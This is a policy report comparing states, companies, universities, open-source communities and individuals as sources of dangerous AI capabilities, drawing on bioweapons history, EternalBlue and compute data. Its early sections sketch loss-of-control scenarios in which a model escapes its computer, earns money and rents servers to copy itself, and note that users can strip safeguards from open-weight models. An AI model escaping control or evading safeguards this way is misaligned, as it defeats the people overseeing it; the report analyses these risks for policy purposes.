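# Where dangerous AI capabilities are most likely to arise: states, companies, universities, open-source communities and individuals

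## What is a dangerous AI capability, and how can the settings that might produce it be compared?

A dangerous AI capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help to cause mass casualties, severe cyber damage or loss of human control. Companies, universities, volunteer programmers, governments and private individuals all build, adapt or use AI systems, with very different budgets and overseers. Policy depends a good deal on which of them is most likely to produce a dangerous capability, because a rule that binds a company selling a chatbot may not reach a secret government programme and does little about a person who has already downloaded a model. Researchers have published lists of possible sources since at least 2016, and biosecurity researchers have studied a similar question about laboratory techniques.

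### Capabilities, thresholds and safeguards

Much of the vocabulary comes from people who test AI models. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list nine dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. They are concerned with harm on the scale of roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their entry on weapons includes a model that gives someone usable instructions for assembling a bioweapon. A model with dangerous cyber capabilities might find an unknown flaw in a hospital network's software, write the code to exploit it and stay hidden once inside. In a loss-of-control case, a model might break out of the computer it runs on, earn money online and use it to rent servers for more copies of itself. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some call it implausible and others find it likely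 enough to worry about, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from its propensity to use its abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. They also point out that developers can train such abilities into a general-purpose model without looking for them. So a dangerous capability can first appear at an organisation with no bad intentions; having the means to train a very capable model may be enough. Brundage, Avin and colleagues gave the underlying reason in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which is that the same ability can have both harmless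 and harmful uses. Programs that search software for flaws help attackers and defenders alike, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it must have stronger protections in place. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) describes two ways to choose the threshold. Evaluators can work out what ability would make the risk unacceptable, or they can start from what likely attackers can already do and set the threshold where the model would enable them to do more. Either way, they should set it while designing the test, so that they don't end up arguing about what counts as dangerous after seeing the score.

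The second method uses uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available tools. A model provides no uplift if its user does no better than they would with a search engine, even if the model recites virology perfectly. Righetti (2025) offers a threshold for uplift in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI. A model meets it if, in a randomised trial, its help enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In tests, real models have come close enough to such thresholds that several companies added protections to models they released in 2025.

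Those protections, called safeguards, are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They work best while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor what goes in and out. Once a developer publishes open weights, the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, a user can remove the safeguards on a private machine. The International AI Safety Report finds misuse of such models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Safeguards aimed at customers also don't cover internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model before, or without, public release. A company can use a model internally for months before any outsider can test it.

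### Six settings and some awkward cases

In this report, a setting is a type of organisation or actor with its own resources, incentives and oversight. Commercial labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They buy enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and recover the cost by selling access to the models. Academic groups usually have far less compute. They publish because their careers depend on it, and some have specialist knowledge, such as virology, that a software company lacks.

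Open-source communities are loose networks of programmers, firms and hobbyists who share and rework published models. None of them can recall a model once it is released. Lone actors and small groups include criminals, terrorists and people who are merely reckless, and they mostly use what others have made. State programmes are AI development or adaptation that a government, its military or its intelligence services run or fund, sometimes expressly to harm an enemy. Classified development means building, training or adapting AI under legal secrecy, so only people with security clearance may know of it.

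The last of these overlaps with the others because it is defined by secrecy rather than ownership. A company that adapts its frontier model under a classified contract has the staff and shareholders of a commercial lab, but the state provides the purpose and the money, and secrecy rules determine who may inspect the work. The other settings overlap too. University teams take military funding, and companies publish model weights that open-source developers use. An insider, someone who steals, leaks or misuses what they are authorised to access, acts alone but from within a large organisation. In such cases, identifying who controls a particular decision is more useful than arguing over the label. The company with the classified contract could refuse to build the system, but after delivery it may have no way to learn how the agency uses it.

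In the earlier paper *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) divided the field differently, by listing eleven kinds of people and organisations that might deliberately create a malevolent AI: militaries, governments, corporations, villains bent on world domination, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers in need of funding. They called the list "very far from being comprehensive". Its categories also overlap, because the first three are organisations and most of the rest are motives, so a psychopath could work for any of the three. They were more useful on conditions, arguing that a group with closed code and no expert oversight board could work almost unseen, behind trade secrecy or "national security". They granted that open code has the opposite drawback, because it lets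 people without much technical skill turn a safe system into a harmful one.

Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors who drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, organised their survey by target: digital systems, physical safety and political life. States, criminals, terrorists and small groups appear throughout as attackers. Their main prediction was that more actors would become able to mount a given attack, mount it more often and pick targets that were once not worth the effort, because AI does some tasks more cheaply than people, can be copied to repeat the same task many times, and spreads fast. They expected some of the most worrying attacks to come from small groups and individuals with very unusual aims. They thought the largest harms were the least likely, because governments and big companies would first protect the targets where an attack would do the most harm. They did not cover accidents,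 including the danger that competing developers neglect safety as they race each other. Neither paper estimates how often any of the groups or individuals it discusses would act.

### First appearance, spread and use

One problem with a single list is that "source" can mean where a capability first appears, where it spreads from, or where someone uses it to do harm. A different setting may rank first at each stage.

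The hydrogen bomb is an example of the same pattern outside AI. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reports that, until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the weapon worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. State programmes had developed the knowledge and a handful of journalists made it public, but the magazine's readers still could not build a bomb. Who can use a capability depends on what it requires besides knowledge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) points out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of practical use only to something like a large state, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

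A commercial lab that wants a better programming assistant might train a model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. Some months later, an open-source group publishes a model nearly as good, or a foreign intelligence service steals the original. A criminal gang or a military unit then uses it to shut down a port. The lab is the place to look for someone trying to prevent the capability from existing, but protecting the port requires thinking about who might attack it. Capabilities can spread quickly. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, though hardware was harder to obtain. A capability may also do damage without spreading to other groups first, because a model can escape human control during internal deployment without anyone having released or stolen it.

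### Counting expected events

To compare settings at the stage of use, one can multiply four quantities:

expected harmful events a year = number of actors × share that have the capability × yearly chance that such an actor attempts or allows harm × chance that it succeeds

"Allows" is there for leaks and accidents. Every figure in the table below is invented, and serves only to show how the sum behaves.

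| Invented case | Actors | Share capable | Attempt or allow harm in a year | Succeed | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | 5 | 90% | 2% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Ill-disposed individuals | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.05 |
| The same individuals after the capability spreads | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 0.15 |

The success column is 100% for state programmes because their 2% already counts only completed harmful uses and leaks. On these numbers, the five programmes cause an event about every eleven years and the individuals cause one every twenty. If the share of individuals who have the capability tripled, they would cause one in less than seven years. The order would reverse once that share passed 0.18%, even if individuals became no more malicious and no more skilled at carrying out an attack.

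The order is just as sensitive to the guess about state programmes. Halving that guess to 1% lowers their figure to 0.045 events a year, below that for individuals, even without any spread. Hardly anyone can know whether 1% or 2% is closer to the truth for a secret programme.

Events also differ in size. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state event kills 100,000 people and an individual's kills 1,000. State programmes then account for 9,000 expected deaths a year, and individuals for 50 before the capability spreads and 150 after. States account for more deaths in both cases, even though individuals cause more events once the capability has spread. But a contagious virus can kill as many people whoever releases it, so whichever group causes more events would also account for more expected deaths.

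Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, studied the trade-off between few strong actors and many weak ones more formally, for biological attacks. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps, and more powerful actors have a better chance at each. Power follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and most have little. If an attack occurs, the perpetrator is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors soon become the more likely source. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong actor has a 90% chance at each step and a weak one 30%. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35% of the time and the weak one about six times in a million, so even a thousand weak actors add very little to the risk. Over three steps, the chances are 73% and 2.7%, so if each actor tries once,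 a thousand weak actors produce about 27 successes on average, compared with 0.73 for the strong one.

AI that does several steps for its user shortens the chain of steps left to complete, which is one reason to expect it to shift danger towards weaker actors. But Sandberg and Nelson add that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor, so help with the easy steps may change little. In a reply, Montague (2023) reads them as placing most of the danger with the numerous weak actors, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract. Montague also treats a single very hard step as the case that could change which actors matter.

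Real estimates of this kind exist for one narrow danger, which is that a lone individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti grouped the people who might do this by training, from about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates to some 200 million people without a relevant degree. In this model, 1% of science and engineering graduates could make the virus in a laboratory without AI help, and 11% could with an AI coach. Across all groups, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000 once AI also helps plan the attack. If nobody adds further protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

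These estimates are judgements more than measurements. Righetti's 90% range for the higher chance runs from 0.15%, the central estimate without AI, to 13%. Six subject-matter experts and five practised forecasters who reviewed the model estimated 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 1%. The International AI Safety Report also describes as uncertain how much biological capabilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing a weapon, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

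### The unilateralist's curse

The more agents who can take a harmful step, the more likely it is that one of them will, even if none means harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several agents who could each take some step on their own, such as publishing a discovery, and who each want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Each agent's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. When the true value is negative, most agents rightly hold back, but the step is still taken if the most optimistic one overestimates its value enough to act.

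If each of n groups independently releases something harmful with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five groups at 1% each, that chance is 4.9%. With a thousand groups at 0.1% each, it is 63%, even though each group is ten times as careful. In the paper's example, agents' errors in judging a step follow a bell curve, and the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. With four agents, there is about an even chance that at least one takes the step.

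The formula assumes that groups act independently, but research groups read the same papers and use the same tests. If all thousand always erred together because they relied on one flawed safety test, the chance of any release would drop from 63% to 0.1%, but if a release happened, all thousand would release. Groups also influence one another. After a first release, the next group may decide that restraint has become pointless, while a scandal can make every group more cautious. The formula also gives every group the same p, yet one reckless group with a 50% chance of releasing is as likely to produce a release as nearly 700 careful groups with a 0.1% chance each.

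Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be slower to act alone. They can pool what they know, vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, the right threshold for four agents is one standard deviation above zero. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year could agree on guidelines. Acting alone can also do good, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Many people are glad that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with his clearance would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, but they argue that the bias is still worth correcting where nothing else restrains people.

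The curse applies most clearly to academic groups and open-source communities, where many well-meaning people can each publish something that nobody can withdraw. It hardly applies to terrorists, who intend harm.

### Why the known cases mislead

Counts of known incidents are a poor source of values for the formula because the public sees far more of some settings than of others. Suppose that twenty individuals and twenty state units misuse AI in the same year, and that ten of the individuals and one of the units become publicly known. The record would then show ten times as many cases among individuals as among state units, even though the actual numbers were equal.

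The cases in the news do tend to involve individuals or armed groups. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) mentions Islamic State operatives who asked AI for help with home-made bombs, and a study that found Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, using it to plan attacks and design explosive devices. It also cites the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025, which law enforcement described as the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and a school shooter in Canada who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. These cases provide little evidence about uplift, since a bomber who asked a chatbot might have found the same answer elsewhere.

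Evidence about such people comes from police investigations and from the reports AI companies publish on users they catch misusing their models, including state-linked hackers. But a company can report only what it sees on its own servers, so it misses most use of open weights on private machines. States classify their own operations, and other governments may not expose them. Brundage and colleagues noted that a government able to name an attacker may keep quiet to protect the source or method that identified the attacker, or to remain free to carry out similar attacks itself.

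Research has a similar gap. Hersman and Nelson complained in TIME in February 2026 that work on AI and weapons of mass destruction had focused on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and paid too little attention to states and terrorist groups. Righetti's model has that same focus. Righetti explicitly leaves misuse by states for separate analysis, so there is no state figure to compare with the model's estimate of 1% a year.

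## What did earlier weapons programmes show about states, insiders and small groups?

Governments hid their biological weapons programmes much as they now hide military AI, but defectors, visiting scientists and opened archives revealed a good deal about them decades later. *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915–2015)* (2017), by W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, counts 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a programme, or about one new state every four years. Few of them used the weapons in war. Japan used them on by far the largest scale, in China in the 1930s and 1940s.

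As far as anyone knows, private groups tried less often. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon: one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the American anthrax letters of 2001. That count leaves out cruder attacks, such as the Rajneeshee cult's contamination of restaurant food in Oregon in 1984, which made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist has yet caused mass casualties with a biological weapon.

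### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at its height and that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000. Those are one insider's figures, but no private group has come near that scale.

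The programme's worst known accident happened at a military site that was not part of Biopreparat. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence analysts doubted this. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and signs of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

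In 1988, Soviet physicians presented the official story in the United States with detailed figures (96 cases and 64 deaths). Some of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time, though they wanted more evidence. They reached the city only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

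They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. In the days before people began to fall ill, the wind had blown along that line only on 2 April, so the team concluded that the spores escaped that day. Infection Control Today, a trade publication, attributes the escape to a faulty filter, drawing partly on Alibek's account.

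Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. Meselson and colleagues found that local hospitals and civilian officials ran the public health response, with little or no help from military personnel. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was quoted in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause, but the head of his disarmament committee then cast doubt on it.

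This case gives a very rough leak rate. If Carus's 23 programmes lasted an average of 15 years each, which is a guess, they ran for a total of 345 programme-years. One known leak that killed dozens of people in that time is a rate of about 0.3% per programme per year. The real rate could be much higher, because Soviet officials kept outside investigators away from this leak for 13 years and may have hidden other leaks more successfully.

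### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to mass killing after the cult failed badly in the 1990 parliamentary elections. In 1990 and again in 1993, members released what they believed to be biological weapons near targets that included the parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

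The cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, and used it to attack the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The two attacks together killed 20 people.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out why its chemical and biological weapons efforts ended so differently. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study carried by the think tank CNAS, quotes him as explaining that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses and lacked that feel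 for bacteria.

The way the cult was organised also hindered its weapons work. About a dozen people around Asahara carried out the crimes themselves and even drove the trucks, and some of them exaggerated their progress to please him. Fear of the police caused further delays. In 1990, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. Three years later, neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

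Bleek thinks Aum's biological weapons effort would have failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, Aum faced a long chain of steps and was weak at most of them. But Bleek blames bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be more competent. Aum also kept trying after each failure, so a group that has failed once may still be dangerous.

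### Know-how, organisation and secrecy

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence at George Mason University, offers a more general explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa and with Aum's. She argues that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, matters more than access to the dangerous materials, equipment and scientific papers that governments and analysts tend to worry about. A biologist may follow a published method exactly and still fail because the person who wrote it left out small habits that seemed too obvious to mention.

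No single person has all the tacit knowledge that a weapons programme needs. The programme therefore has to bring together people with different skills, keep them for years and let them correct one another. Whether it does so depends on its managers and political leaders. Secrecy makes this harder, because a secret programme usually tells each worker only what their own task requires, and people who could solve each other's problems may never meet. When the Soviet programme moved work to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff there needed years to succeed, even with written instructions and experienced people from the older sites. The American programme, which ended in 1969, let its specialists work together more freely.

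The Soviet case also limits the argument, because the programme became the largest in the world even though its work was compartmentalised. It had tens of thousands of staff and decades to work in. Secrecy made it slower and more expensive, but a large state can absorb delay and expense more easily than a cult can. Explanations of Aum's failure may also be shaped by hindsight. If its biological attacks had worked, historians might have credited its small, loyal inner circle. Tacit knowledge can also become less of a barrier over time, as commercial suppliers sell ready-made kits and services for work that once took long practice.

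### An insider: the anthrax letters

An insider may already have the training and materials that an outside group lacks. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and to two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing the case, so no court tested the evidence.

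After linking the spores to a flask at the Army laboratory, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to examine the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link "not as conclusive as stated". The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations could have arisen separately elsewhere. Laboratories around the world held the same strain, and flaws in the FBI's collection of comparison samples weakened the match further. The council's committee could not say how much skill the sender needed.

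The National Academies committee did not examine the rest of the case. It offered no view on anyone's guilt and saw no classified material, according to the Academies' news release, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). In *Anthrax* (2014), Congress's audit office, GAO, criticised the FBI for leaving out measures of statistical uncertainty, but it also took no position on the FBI's conclusion. The FBI and the Justice Department said in response to the 2011 review that the genetic work had given investigators a critical lead, and they stood by their finding against Ivins.

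If the investigators were right, one employee of a defensive laboratory did what Aum could not do with thousands of members and millions of dollars. The state had supplied the training, the equipment, the bacteria and a legitimate reason to handle them. The FBI still needed years and about 600,000 investigator hours to settle on a culprit. If the investigators were wrong, the case is weak evidence about insiders, because nobody knows who sent the letters.

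### A leaked exploit: EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit, code that took advantage of a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept it for its own operations. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online with other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, as the company explains in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), but many organisations had not installed it.

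Four weeks after the leak, on 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It disrupted Britain's National Health Service (NHS) particularly badly, although the attackers had not singled it out. A security researcher activated a kill switch that evening. The US government later blamed North Korea.

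NotPetya followed in June. It mainly destroyed data, though it looked like another ransom demand. Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) that Britain and then the White House had attributed it to the Russian military. About 80% of the damage fell on Ukraine, according to the security firm ESET, but the program also spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

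Estimates of WannaCry's total damage vary widely. Within days of the attack, the risk-modelling firm Cyence put the cost at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions (CBS News, *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion*, 2017). Two months later, Reuters (2017) put it at $8 billion in its coverage of a study by Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The British health department later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for computer support after the attack (Digital Health, 2018).

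*Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*, an ITPro article, reports that the Lloyd's and Cyence study put the cost of NotPetya at $850 million. That was far too low, since the drug company Merck alone went on to report $870 million in damage. The White House later estimated the total at $10 billion. EternalBlue doesn't account for all of the damage, because NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords.

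Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws instead of reporting them so they could be fixed. American officials answered that they disclose most of the flaws they find, according to Fortune (2017). The leak let anyone with some skill use the exploit, but the two most damaging attacks came from states, if the official attributions are correct. So even when a capability becomes widely available, well-organised and well-funded groups may still do the most harm with it.

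### How far the comparison with AI holds

In these cases, states built the most capable weapons, and some of the harm came through accidents, leaks and probably an insider. Small groups mostly failed at the hardest tasks. AI differs because companies, rather than governments, now train the most capable models. A weapons programme begins with a decision to build a weapon, which spies or inspectors can try to detect, but a company may produce a dangerous capability without deciding to. The Soviet record is therefore a better guide to what a government might do with a model once it has one, particularly if it adapts the model in secret, as the United States has run some of its biodefence projects. The anthrax letters are relevant to companies as well as governments, since both have to trust employees with dangerous things.

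AI may also weaken the barrier that Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Someone with no experienced colleague to ask could use a model to work out why an experiment failed, and researchers have begun trials to measure how much this helps novices. AI might also make secrecy less of a handicap, because a cult or classified unit that dares not consult outside experts could use a model on its own computers instead. But a model cannot give anyone the manual skill that comes from practice, and Aum's leaders might have misled Asahara about their progress even if they had had a model to consult.

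The largest difference is how easily the capability can be copied. Biological skill spread slowly because it mostly moved with the people who had it. A model's weights are a file, so a thief can take the whole capability at once and share it almost for free. This makes EternalBlue a closer precedent for a stolen model than anything from biology. Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, which protected every computer that installed the repair, but no single repair can protect against a model with thousands of uses. However, EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware.

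## Who can build the most capable systems, and who can obtain them without building them?

Very few organisations can afford the hardware needed to train a frontier model. The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the software uses, and the length of the run. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the most powerful publicly known AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households. If it ran for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed (round figures chosen for illustration), it would carry out about 7 × 10^26 operations. A university with 500 similar chips would need about 110 years to do the same.

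The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Outsiders have to estimate the compute used for the newest models from the hardware or from test scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their largest models.

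### Compute and money

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading labs had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of a widely used Nvidia chip, the H100. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so if the two estimates are comparable, these five labs use about a third of all AI compute. They don't use all of it for training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users.

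OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and its power supply rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9. Since August 2024, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. According to *Follow the CAPEX*, by the industry commentator Fitzgerald (2026), Amazon expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, although some of Amazon's share pays for things like warehouses. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion, and reports that the spending is reducing their cash and worrying investors. If investors lost patience, the labs might be affected quickly, because OpenAI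 and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies.

### How companies overtook governments and universities

Governments owned the leading AI supercomputers until recently. The table lists the most powerful known one at four dates, using data from Pilz and colleagues.

| Date | Machine | Owner | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government laboratory | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
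| June 2022 | Frontier | US government laboratory | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta's GenAI cluster | Company | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | Company | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Companies owned less than 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. Epoch AI found that public computing power still grew 1.8-fold a year, while private computing power grew 2.7-fold.

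The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it captures public machines better than private ones, because governments publish more about their machines, so the real shift may be larger. That reasoning doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, whose computers would not appear in public records. A ministry or a university can also get access to hardware it doesn't own by renting it from a company. About three-quarters of the computing performance in the dataset is in the United States and 15% is in China, which leaves most other governments far behind in both ownership and access.

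Companies lead by even more in the models themselves. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counts, companies made 87 (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made the most. Epoch AI's staff choose which models count as notable, based on technical advance, citations or historical importance, and they can only choose from models they know about. The count is therefore good evidence about universities, because they publish their work, but very weak evidence about classified development.

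### What earlier surveys found

The field looked more mixed a decade ago. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) searched for every active project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). He found 45, most of them at universities or companies.

An update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 projects. Private companies hosted 39 of them at least in part, universities 15, listed companies six, non-profits six and governments three, while seven had no institutional home. Much of the apparent surge in company projects over three years came from better searching. The 2020 team also searched a business database and the code-sharing site GitHub, and concluded that at least 70 projects had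 been active in 2017, including 32 at private companies and 21 at universities. By that corrected count, private companies gained seven projects and universities lost six, largely because project leaders left for other work.

Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military links. Most of these were grants for basic research from American military funders, though one company, Cycorp, had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of a military pursuing general AI as a major strategic goal. However, they could rule out military links for only two projects, and could not tell for the other 61. They also found six projects that had been active in 2017 but had left no public trace at the time, and guessed that a similar number might be hidden in 2020.

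Counting projects also gave a poor idea of who mattered. The four largest in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, both of which have since ended. Anthropic and xAI, now among the five labs with the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates, did not yet exist.

### Does the cost of training still keep others out?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint by Grogan (2026), argues that it no longer does. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, matched a leading OpenAI model at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. The preprint also notes that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, and got better results by improving the later stages.

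The DeepSeek figure, though, covers only the final training run and excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A cheaper method also helps the companies with the most hardware, because they can use it to train larger models. Grogan is more convincing about how soon others can match a known capability than about who will reach a new one first.

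### Six ways to get a capability without building it

A government or large company can negotiate a contract with an AI developer for more than the public gets. The developer may adapt the model, install it on the customer's own network or relax some safeguards. The customer needs money and a developer willing to sell. States have more leverage than other customers because they can pass laws and can exclude a company from public contracts, as the US government did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026.

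Almost anyone with a payment card, including a lone actor, can use a model that cost billions to develop by paying for a subscription or a modest usage bill. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. They offered 45 of that year's 95 notable models this way. But the developer's safeguards stay in place, and the developer can close the customer's account.

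Open weights remove that dependence on the developer for criminals and ministries alike. Grogan argues that they especially suit governments, because no vendor can withdraw a model whose weights the government already holds. The weights are free, but users still have to pay for the hardware to run them. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 was built, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so the weights alone need nine chips. A small company or a university department can rent that many, and an individual can run a smaller model on a good home computer. The main drawback of open weights is that the best open models usually arrive some time after the best closed ones.

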